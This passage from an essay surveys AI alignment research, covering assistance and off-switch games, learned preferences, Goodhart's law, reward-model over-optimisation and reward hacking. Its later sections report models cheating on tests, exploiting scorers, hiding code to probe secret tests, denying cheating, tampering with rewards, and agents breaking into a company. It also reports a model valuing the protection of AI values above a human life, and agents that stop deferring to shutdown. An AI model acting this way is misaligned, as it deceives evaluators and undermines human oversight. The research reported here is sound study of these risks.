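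This would be a good argument if the AI were mistaken about a fact, like an engineer whose bridges fall down because she thinks the cracks in them are harmless. But the AI with the drip needn't believe anything false. Like Hibbard's smile maximiser, it can see its programmers' mistake and still choose the plan that scores highest. Rob Bensinger gives this reply in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013).

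In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) illustrates the gap between understanding and caring with Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone who watches him learns what he wants and how to get it, but this gives her a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Hunters also think about what an animal wants, so that they can kill it. Byrnes suggests that people overlook this gap because most of us have social instincts that make us care about fitting in, so we pick up a little of other people's motivation whenever we watch them.

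Loosemore is right that nobody has to build an agent that treats its goal code as final. But the designers would still have to decide what the agent should do when its code conflicts with people's wishes.

### Could an agent reason its way to ethics?

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) offers a different reason for optimism. Even a goal such as making paperclips is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper, or paperclips that nobody can use because the agent has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the agent will have to learn what its final goal is.

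How anyone could learn values is an old puzzle, because learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the agent used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and possible goals fit together, and that coherence is too formal to be a goal itself.

He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the agent will see itself as part of a chain of beings that pass on goals. Its designers come earlier in the chain, so it will interpret its goal in light of theirs and make useful paperclips. Their goals are connected to other people's, so the agent will look for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks may just be what ethical reasoning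 is.

The step from descendants to designers seems the weakest. An agent with nearly any goal has a reason to want successors who share it, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. For example, a farmer may want her children to keep the farm without feeling bound by her grandfather's wish that she become a nun. Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

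He also exempts agents whose goals are simple enough to specify completely in advance. A happiness score from a fixed neural network is more complex, but it is also completely specified, since it already gives every outcome a number and leaves no part of the goal for the agent to fill in.

### Assistance games

Designers could instead make the agent uncertain about its goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this, now usually called an assistance game. The two players, a human and a machine, both receive the human's utility as their payoff, but only the human knows her utility function. The machine starts with a probability for each function she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches what she does.

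This gives the human a reason to teach the machine. In an example adapted from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Ana values a paperclip at 52p and a staple at 48p. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine will then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Working alone, Ana would make two paperclips. But the machine would infer a strong preference from this and make 90 more, for a total value of £47.84. She makes one of each instead, so the machine infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of £51. The machine has to recognise that she chose this as a signal, or it will draw the wrong conclusion about her preferences.

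The agent also has a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, analyses this. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +60 or −100 to a person, and the person knows which but the agent does not. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, the person allows the action if it is worth +60 and switches the agent off if it is worth −100, so the expected value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. The agent therefore waits, although nobody has told it to value obedience.

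The next table shows what happens as the agent becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is worth +60 | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to the person | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 20 | 0 | 45 | 25 |
| 90% | 44 | 0 | 54 | 10 |
| 99% | 58.4 | 0 | 59.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

An agent gains from asking a person first only when the person would stop a bad action. If the agent is certain the action is good, it expects to gain nothing by asking. If waiting for an answer loses even 2 units of value, an agent that is 99% sure acts without asking.

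People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, the agent does better by acting without deferring to them once it is about 94% sure the action is good. That may be what we want when the agent knows better, as when a toddler reaches for the off switch of a self-driving car. But an agent that is confident for bad reasons will also act without deferring.

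### When the agent stops asking

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines this worry in CIRL, the original assistance game. It constructs cases in which programmers make an error in the set of utility functions that the agent considers possible, and the error removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose every function in the set measures only pleasure. If people object to the drip, the agent concludes that they are confused about what will please them, because it has assigned zero probability to their valuing anything besides pleasure.

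Yudkowsky calls a related problem "fully updated deference". An agent may still be uncertain after it has learned everything people can teach it. Asking again won't help, so it maximises the probability-weighted average of the utility functions it still considers possible. Petersen describes an agent of this kind that Bostrom considered, which weights every possible utility function by how likely it is to be the right one. Petersen objects that this mostly moves the difficulty to specifying what makes a utility function right.

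The average is also a weighted sum, with probabilities as the weights. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that only happiness matters and that only autonomy matters. As before, a unit of resources yields 3 of happiness or 1 of autonomy. Spending all 100 units on happiness gives an expected value of 0.5 × 300 = 150, while spending them all on autonomy gives 0.5 × 100 = 50. So the agent spends everything on happiness, although it is only 50% sure that happiness matters at all. Its uncertainty makes it ask questions, but once it has no more to ask, it chooses a corner solution, as an agent with fixed weights does.

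Assistance games are still a considerable improvement on a fixed sum. An agent that can learn it was wrong about autonomy is much safer than one that can't, and people might have years to correct it. But they need the agent to stay uncertain for as long as it could still be wrong about something important, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

### What can an agent learn from what people do?

An agent can infer someone's values from her behaviour only if it makes assumptions about how well she pursues them. If a man loses every game of chess, he might want to win and be bad at chess, or want to lose and be very good at it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle such cases. The theory that a person badly pursues one set of values can be about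 as simple as the theory that she perfectly pursues another, and both can fit everything she does. People usually choose correctly because they already know a lot about what other people are like.

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people are like, so designers might ask it to estimate a person's utilities from a description. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests six models by asking about a user's preferences in more than one way and comparing the answers, using examples about flights, apartments and hotels.

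For example, suppose a model estimates that a direct flight is worth £300 to Ana and a flight with a stop is worth £220. It should then also estimate that she would be indifferent between them if the direct flight cost £80 more. The models' answers were persistently inconsistent, particularly across different types of question. If a model answered £40 to the second question and the direct flight cost £60 more, an assistant would book a different flight depending on which question its programmer had asked. The inconsistency might do little harm in a travel assistant that shows Ana both flights, but it would do more in an agent that acted on one set of numbers without asking her.

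Developers of current chatbots usually rely on a reward model instead. They show raters two outputs, A and B, record which one each rater prefers, and train the reward model to give each output a score r, so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%.

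The reward model therefore learns which output raters are likely to pick, which may not be the one that is better for them. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a simulated robot that people were training to grasp an object. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. Raters may also approve of a false medical answer if they can't tell that it's false. As Eckersley points out, one score per output also can't represent a rater who is torn between two values. And a system that optimises the score too strongly can find outputs that score well but that nobody wants.

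A single score also combines different people's preferences. If 60% of raters like blunt advice and 40% like gentle advice, the reward model scores blunt advice higher, and a chatbot that always produced the highest-scoring output would be blunt with everyone. A learned objective still aggregates preferences, and whoever recruits the raters decides whose preferences count and by how much.

### Changing the preferences it learns

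Even an agent that measured preferences perfectly might find it easier to change them than to satisfy them. Suppose Ana rates an evening of documentaries at 6 and an evening of angry political videos at 5, but after ten evenings of angry videos her taste would change and she would rate them at 9. Over 100 evenings, her ratings would total 600 for documentaries and 10 × 5 + 90 × 9 = 860 for angry videos. An agent that maximises the total would therefore show her the angry videos and change her taste. Her ratings may then stay high for the rest of the year, and the agent's designers will not be able to tell from them that something has gone wrong.

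Scoring all 100 evenings by Ana's present tastes fixes this case, because the angry videos then get only 500. This is close to Hibbard's proposal to let people as they are today judge the future. But the agent would then never encourage her to learn the piano if she dislikes practising and can't yet imagine enjoying playing. People often want their tastes to develop, and they are sometimes glad of a change they had resisted.

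*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should do when its actions can change what people want. Each one either allows some influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The standard assistance game doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the human's utility function stays the same.

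The agent would need a test to tell education from manipulation. Designers lacked that test when they tried to define self-government, and the agent can't find it by collecting more preferences, because it may be changing those preferences.

### Have language models acquired values of their own?

The agents discussed so far learn what people value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models also develop values of their own that nobody chose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

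They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), and

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is 1 unit better on average and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one list of utilities can account for the model's choices across many pairs.

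The fit was better for larger models, which gave more decisive answers and contradicted themselves less. In the largest, the chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted about 92% of choices, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

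Some of the values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Mazeika and colleagues then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They write that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

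These fitted utilities rise with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, rather than with the number itself. An agent that maximised this function would consider saving ten people for certain as good as an even chance of saving one person or 100. An agent whose values emerge from training may therefore be more cautious than one that maximises a plain sum, though nobody chose the curve for that reason.

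The logarithm also makes the exchange rates sensitive to the difference in b. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life is worth e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. If the difference in b is halved, Japan still ranks higher, but the rate falls to about three.

### Do the results hold up?

Critics soon found that the results depended on how the question was worded. The original asked which state of the world the model preferred, without making clear that saving one group meant letting the other die. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with the released code and got an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the question stated who would die under each option, the rate fell to about 1.7.

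The critic suggested that models may have treated the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. It is good news that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria, but the same news about someone in the United States is more worrying because it suggests an outbreak. A person could prefer the first piece of news and still value both lives equally. Mazeika replied that his team had meant to compare states of the world in roughly this sense. He agreed that a model doesn't have a single utility function, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one to one. He maintained that the models still have utilities in a meaningful sense. Even if they do, most readers wouldn't take "the value of a life" to mean a preference between pieces of news.

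*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes, presenting the choices either as bare questions or within a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

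One such change bears directly on safety. When Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Claude was also the most sensitive to context of the five models, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Values can therefore become more coherent within one kind of question while differing more between kinds.

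Trhlik and colleagues don't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what the user expects to read. A school essay, for example, may call for a different argument. Their figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five settings, and the typical difference between two settings was about 1.55 times. Even so, a designer who had measured the exchange rates in one setting would know little about them in another.

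A model might also express a preference without acting on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first reproduced the coherent choices in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

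| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often judges preferred the first version, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work and a harmful cause made it worse, so its quality could clearly change. But offering the models what they had said they wanted made no detectable difference. This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals that drive everything a model does.

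The utilities may still have an effect. Writing a better essay for a promised reward is an indirect way to pursue an outcome, and a model might still favour that outcome when it can choose it directly. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals. An agent that allocated medical supplies would be choosing outcomes directly, so its exchange rates could matter a great deal.

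### Will literal-minded agents return?

Current language models usually interpret instructions sensibly. Asked to help make more paperclips, they suggest cheaper wire or a better machine, not anything that would harm people. Loosemore's critics expected trouble from an agent that understood people perfectly but didn't care, and chatbots mostly don't behave like that. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the old examples still matter.

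Byrnes thinks they do, because he expects future systems to get their abilities in a different way. A language model learns from predicting human text to produce what a person would say in a similar situation, and it picks up human habits and wishes in the process. Reinforcement learning from raters' judgements then makes some of these patterns more likely. He calls this a gentle thumb on the scale and notes that developers often add a penalty to keep the model close to what it learned from text.

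Byrnes worries about a system he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which wouldn't imitate people at all. It would learn its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a reward function that somebody has written in code. Watching people would teach it what they want, as watching Ahmed does, but its desires would come from the reward. Byrnes recalls a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. He expects such failures to return as a serious problem in systems that can make plans about the real world.

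This is mainly a prediction about a type of AI that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes accepts that language models at the time he wrote generally seemed nice and probably weren't secretly scheming. But he warns that they get less safe as developers rely more on rewards for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a test. Those rewards reinforce whatever succeeds, which can include cheating, and they weaken the influence of human text. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation, and is unsure whether better training could prevent it.

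One could try to carry the common sense over by training a network on human judgements and using its output as the new system's reward. Byrnes doubts this would work. He thinks such a system needs much stronger optimisation than a chatbot does, and a reward based on what raters see can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". That seems a serious objection to using raters' approval as the whole objective. Imitation may still matter, though, since developers might keep starting from models of human text even as they add more reinforcement learning.

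Despite some pessimism, Byrnes thinks designers could in principle write a reward function that makes an AI care about people, because something in the human brain already makes people care about each other. He also thinks a very capable AI could value how it acts as well as what results, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. Such an AI wouldn't purely maximise outcomes.

### What developers tell their models to value

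The largest developers haven't asked their models to maximise a sum of happiness and autonomy. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies mostly on the model's judgement. It lists many values to weigh when a request could do harm, including people's welfare and autonomy, without giving them numerical weights. It tells Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, even choices Claude wouldn't make, and to care about their long-term interests without being paternalistic.

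The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, since they limit Claude's own actions and don't give it a goal of preventing such weapons by any available means. Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include maximising users' autonomy among the company's aims, but only as far as is safe and feasible. The model itself is told, much as an employee would be, to follow legitimate instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority, and not to adopt further goals of its own, such as preserving itself or gathering resources.

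Both companies' documents thus avoid a simple sum of human values. But developers use the documents only to guide training, and a model can learn to discuss respect for autonomy fluently without giving it much weight when it acts. If the model also earns rewards for finishing difficult tasks, it may learn to finish them in ways its constitution forbids.

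## Does the problem grow as agents become more capable?

A reward for finishing tasks is a proxy, and so is any measure of happiness or autonomy that designers could give an agent. People knew long before AI that a proxy can fail once somebody tries to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a government rewards hospitals for short waiting lists, a hospital can shorten its list by treating patients sooner or by putting off adding their names.

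The law alone does not determine whether a more capable agent makes the failure worse. A more able hospital manager is better at both treating patients and hiding them. But ability also lets an agent push the world into states so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal, and gives it more ways to raise the measure without achieving the goal. For example, an agent that maximises smiles has to tell good jokes at first, but once it learns how to build smiling faces, it can do that instead.

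### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models agents whose objectives omit something people care about. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent's objective is a proxy for the person's utility that counts only some of the attributes, and the agent pushes this proxy towards the highest value that resources allow.

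For example, let happiness, pain relief and friendship share 100 units of resources, and suppose the designers forget friendship:

true value = √happiness + √pain relief + √friendship

proxy = √happiness + √pain relief

If each attribute gets a third of the resources, the proxy is 11.5 and true value is 17.3. The agent can raise the proxy by taking resources from friendship, and the proxy is highest when happiness and pain relief get 50 units each. The proxy and true value are then both 14.1, because friendship gets nothing. The last column of the table shows what happens if true value is the sum of the logarithms instead.

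| Units left for friendship | Proxy | True value, with square roots | True value, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | Falls without limit |

If the true value is logarithmic, most of the damage comes from removing the last unit of something like friendship. Removing that unit adds less than 0.1 to the proxy, but the loss in true value is unbounded as friendship approaches zero. An agent too weak to find the last unit would do limited harm, whereas a maximiser that could find it would remove it for the small gain in the proxy.

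Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. That might be tolerable, if the minimum isn't very bad. Their main theorem says when it won't be. Pick any level of utility, however low. An agent that fully optimises an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or below, on two conditions:

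- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or below the chosen level. Formally, for every level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proxy can be any continuous function that increases with every attribute it counts. The first condition is also necessary, because without it an agent could maximise at least one incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

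The square-root example fails the second condition because friendship can't fall below zero, and having none lowers the score by only a few points. This makes Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile more precise, since omitting an attribute is disastrous only when it can fall far enough to ruin everything else.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Earlier, diminishing returns on each listed value stopped the agent from putting all its resources into happiness. But they also make it harmful to leave a value off the list. If true value were a plain sum, the agent could move a unit from friendship to happiness without changing the total, so omitting friendship would do no harm.

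An incomplete proxy can also work well for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 units each of variety and well-being.

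| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Anyone who checked the site halfway through would have found that raising the proxy had improved it, and a weak agent might never get past that point.

The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they replace the proxy as their priorities shift, provided the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for them to react. A more capable agent would probably change the world faster, so this safeguard gets weaker as people need it more.

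### Sudden changes in behaviour

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes early experiments with reinforcement learning agents trained in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. The experiments used nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right things the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with a related one, and one measured the right kind of thing in only part of the area. Designers of a welfare objective could easily make any of these mistakes.

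Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that was trying to join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. This can raise the average speed. If nine cars are on the motorway and merging slows all ten to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the tenth car stays on the slip road, its passengers never arrive, but the average is 27 because the other nine cars travel at 30.

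In the pandemic simulation, the true objective included health, the economy and political cost, but one proxy left out political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when few infections were visible. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but a real government acting this early might have faced public unrest.

The insulin case is less convincing. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, but many patients would gladly pay more to be safer.

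Pan and colleagues found no such drop with the other four proxies as agents became more capable. In Riverraid, for instance, they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

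The abruptness seems more important than the count of five in nine, since Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves. Someone who had watched only the smaller traffic networks would have no reason to expect the larger ones to block the slip road. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rise together wouldn't have been enough either, because in most of the cases they did. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

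These were small networks in narrow simulations, but *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold in language models. In one environment, models visibly exploited their scoring only beyond a certain scale, once they could also show, when questioned, some understanding of how the evaluator could go wrong. Models trained to follow instructions showed more of this understanding than base models did. The paper suggests that safety training can partly stop a model from acting on this understanding.

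### Over-optimised reward models

Language models made it possible to measure Goodhart's law more exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed quality ratings for thousands of outputs, and human ratings cost too much. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

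They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation later lowers the score.

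For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so anyone can work out the curve. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues found their formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on 60,000.

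Larger proxy models and more training data weakened the decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. So better measurement lets an agent optimise further before it does harm. But developers have no gold score for what people really want, so they can't easily see when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for limiting how hard an agent optimises, including quantilisers, which pick at random among good actions.

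Gao and colleagues optimised two models, with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Although they tested only two sizes, the result suggests that the danger comes from how hard a system optimises, and that size matters mainly when it lets the system optimise harder.

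Gao and colleagues also discuss why the gold score falls, using four kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The mildest comes from noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers owe part of their scores to luck. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. True quality still rises, so such noise can't explain a fall.

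Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to extreme cases, where patterns learned from ordinary answers no longer hold. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when an answer runs to many pages. A proxy can also rely on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Finally, a system might manipulate the measure on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models became strong enough.

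Later papers have extended this work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't remove the problem. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often took the proxy as given, and treats the amount of preference data and the distance a system may move as separate budgets. This seems useful because a developer can collect more data before letting a system move further.

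### When a few errors are enormous

How badly optimisation fails depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. Suppose a happiness meter reads nearly every plan correctly. Ordinary plans are worth between 0 and 10, but for one plan in a million the meter reads 1,000 when the plan is worth only 5. An agent that compares 100 plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across such a plan, so it will almost certainly choose an ordinary plan worth nearly 10. A more capable agent that compares ten million plans will almost certainly find a misread plan and choose it, which gives a worse result despite the higher reading.

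Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They write the proxy as

U = V + X

where V is true value and X is error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would allow. Wealth is roughly like this and height isn't, which is why one person can own a million times more than another but can't be a million times taller.

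If the errors are light-tailed enough and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting for higher and higher proxy scores makes true value grow without limit, so an imperfect proxy is good enough. If the errors have a heavy enough tail compared with true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the average true value of the selected outcomes falls back to that of an outcome picked at random.

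Kwa and colleagues show that the common practice of penalising a model's KL divergence from its original behaviour may not help when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before 999 times in 1,000 and once produce an output that the proxy wrongly scores at a million. This would raise its average score by about 1,000 while barely changing its behaviour.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two publicly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is a good sign for those two models. But the reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent, and the researchers think real errors probably aren't. They add that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future rewards may have them.

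According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a proxy can remain useful, become useless or become harmful as optimisation gets stronger, and it generally does worse when its errors are heavier-tailed relative to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the relationship between the goal and the error also matters. In one example, where the size of the error depends on the goal, optimisation drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer who knew only how large the errors could get might therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

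An agent that maximises an uncapped total of welfare looks especially vulnerable to large errors. If it mistakes one kind of device for a happy mind, it can build a trillion of them, and each copy adds to the error. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the catastrophe in their theorem.

### Models that exploit their tests

Since 2022, language models have begun to manipulate the measure on purpose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives examples from several developers' models. On programming and research tasks, some models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. The models seemed to know that users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. This is a small, real example of the gap Loosemore's critics described between understanding what people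 want and caring about it.

By June 2026, cheating had made it hard to measure how capable a model was. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

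| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and instructions, as well as on the model's own tendencies. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

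Such behaviour can also spread beyond the test. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys studies in which cheating in one setting led to worse behaviour in others. In one study, models that had learned simple forms of gaming sometimes tampered with their own rewards without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence from this study and one other weak but positive. The tampering happened less than 1% of the time, after an artificial sequence of training in gaming, but it persisted despite attempts to train it away.

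### Do stronger models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any pass means the model cheated. Stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern on long programming tasks that models can complete honestly. It compares scores on tests the model can see with scores on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones, because they were better at working out what the tests were for. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests.

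*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, though cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Models of all kinds cheated much more on ambiguous problems, but the benchmark included only nine of these. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger size and a better reward both reduced reward hacking. The best combination still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

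These results may conflict less than they seem to. A stronger model can do more tasks properly, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at cheating on the tasks it can't do. Suppose a weak model can solve 40% of tasks and cheats on 10% of the rest, while a strong one can solve 90% and cheats on half of the rest. The weak model cheats on 6% of all tasks and the strong one on 5%, even though the strong one is five times as likely to cheat on a task it can't solve.

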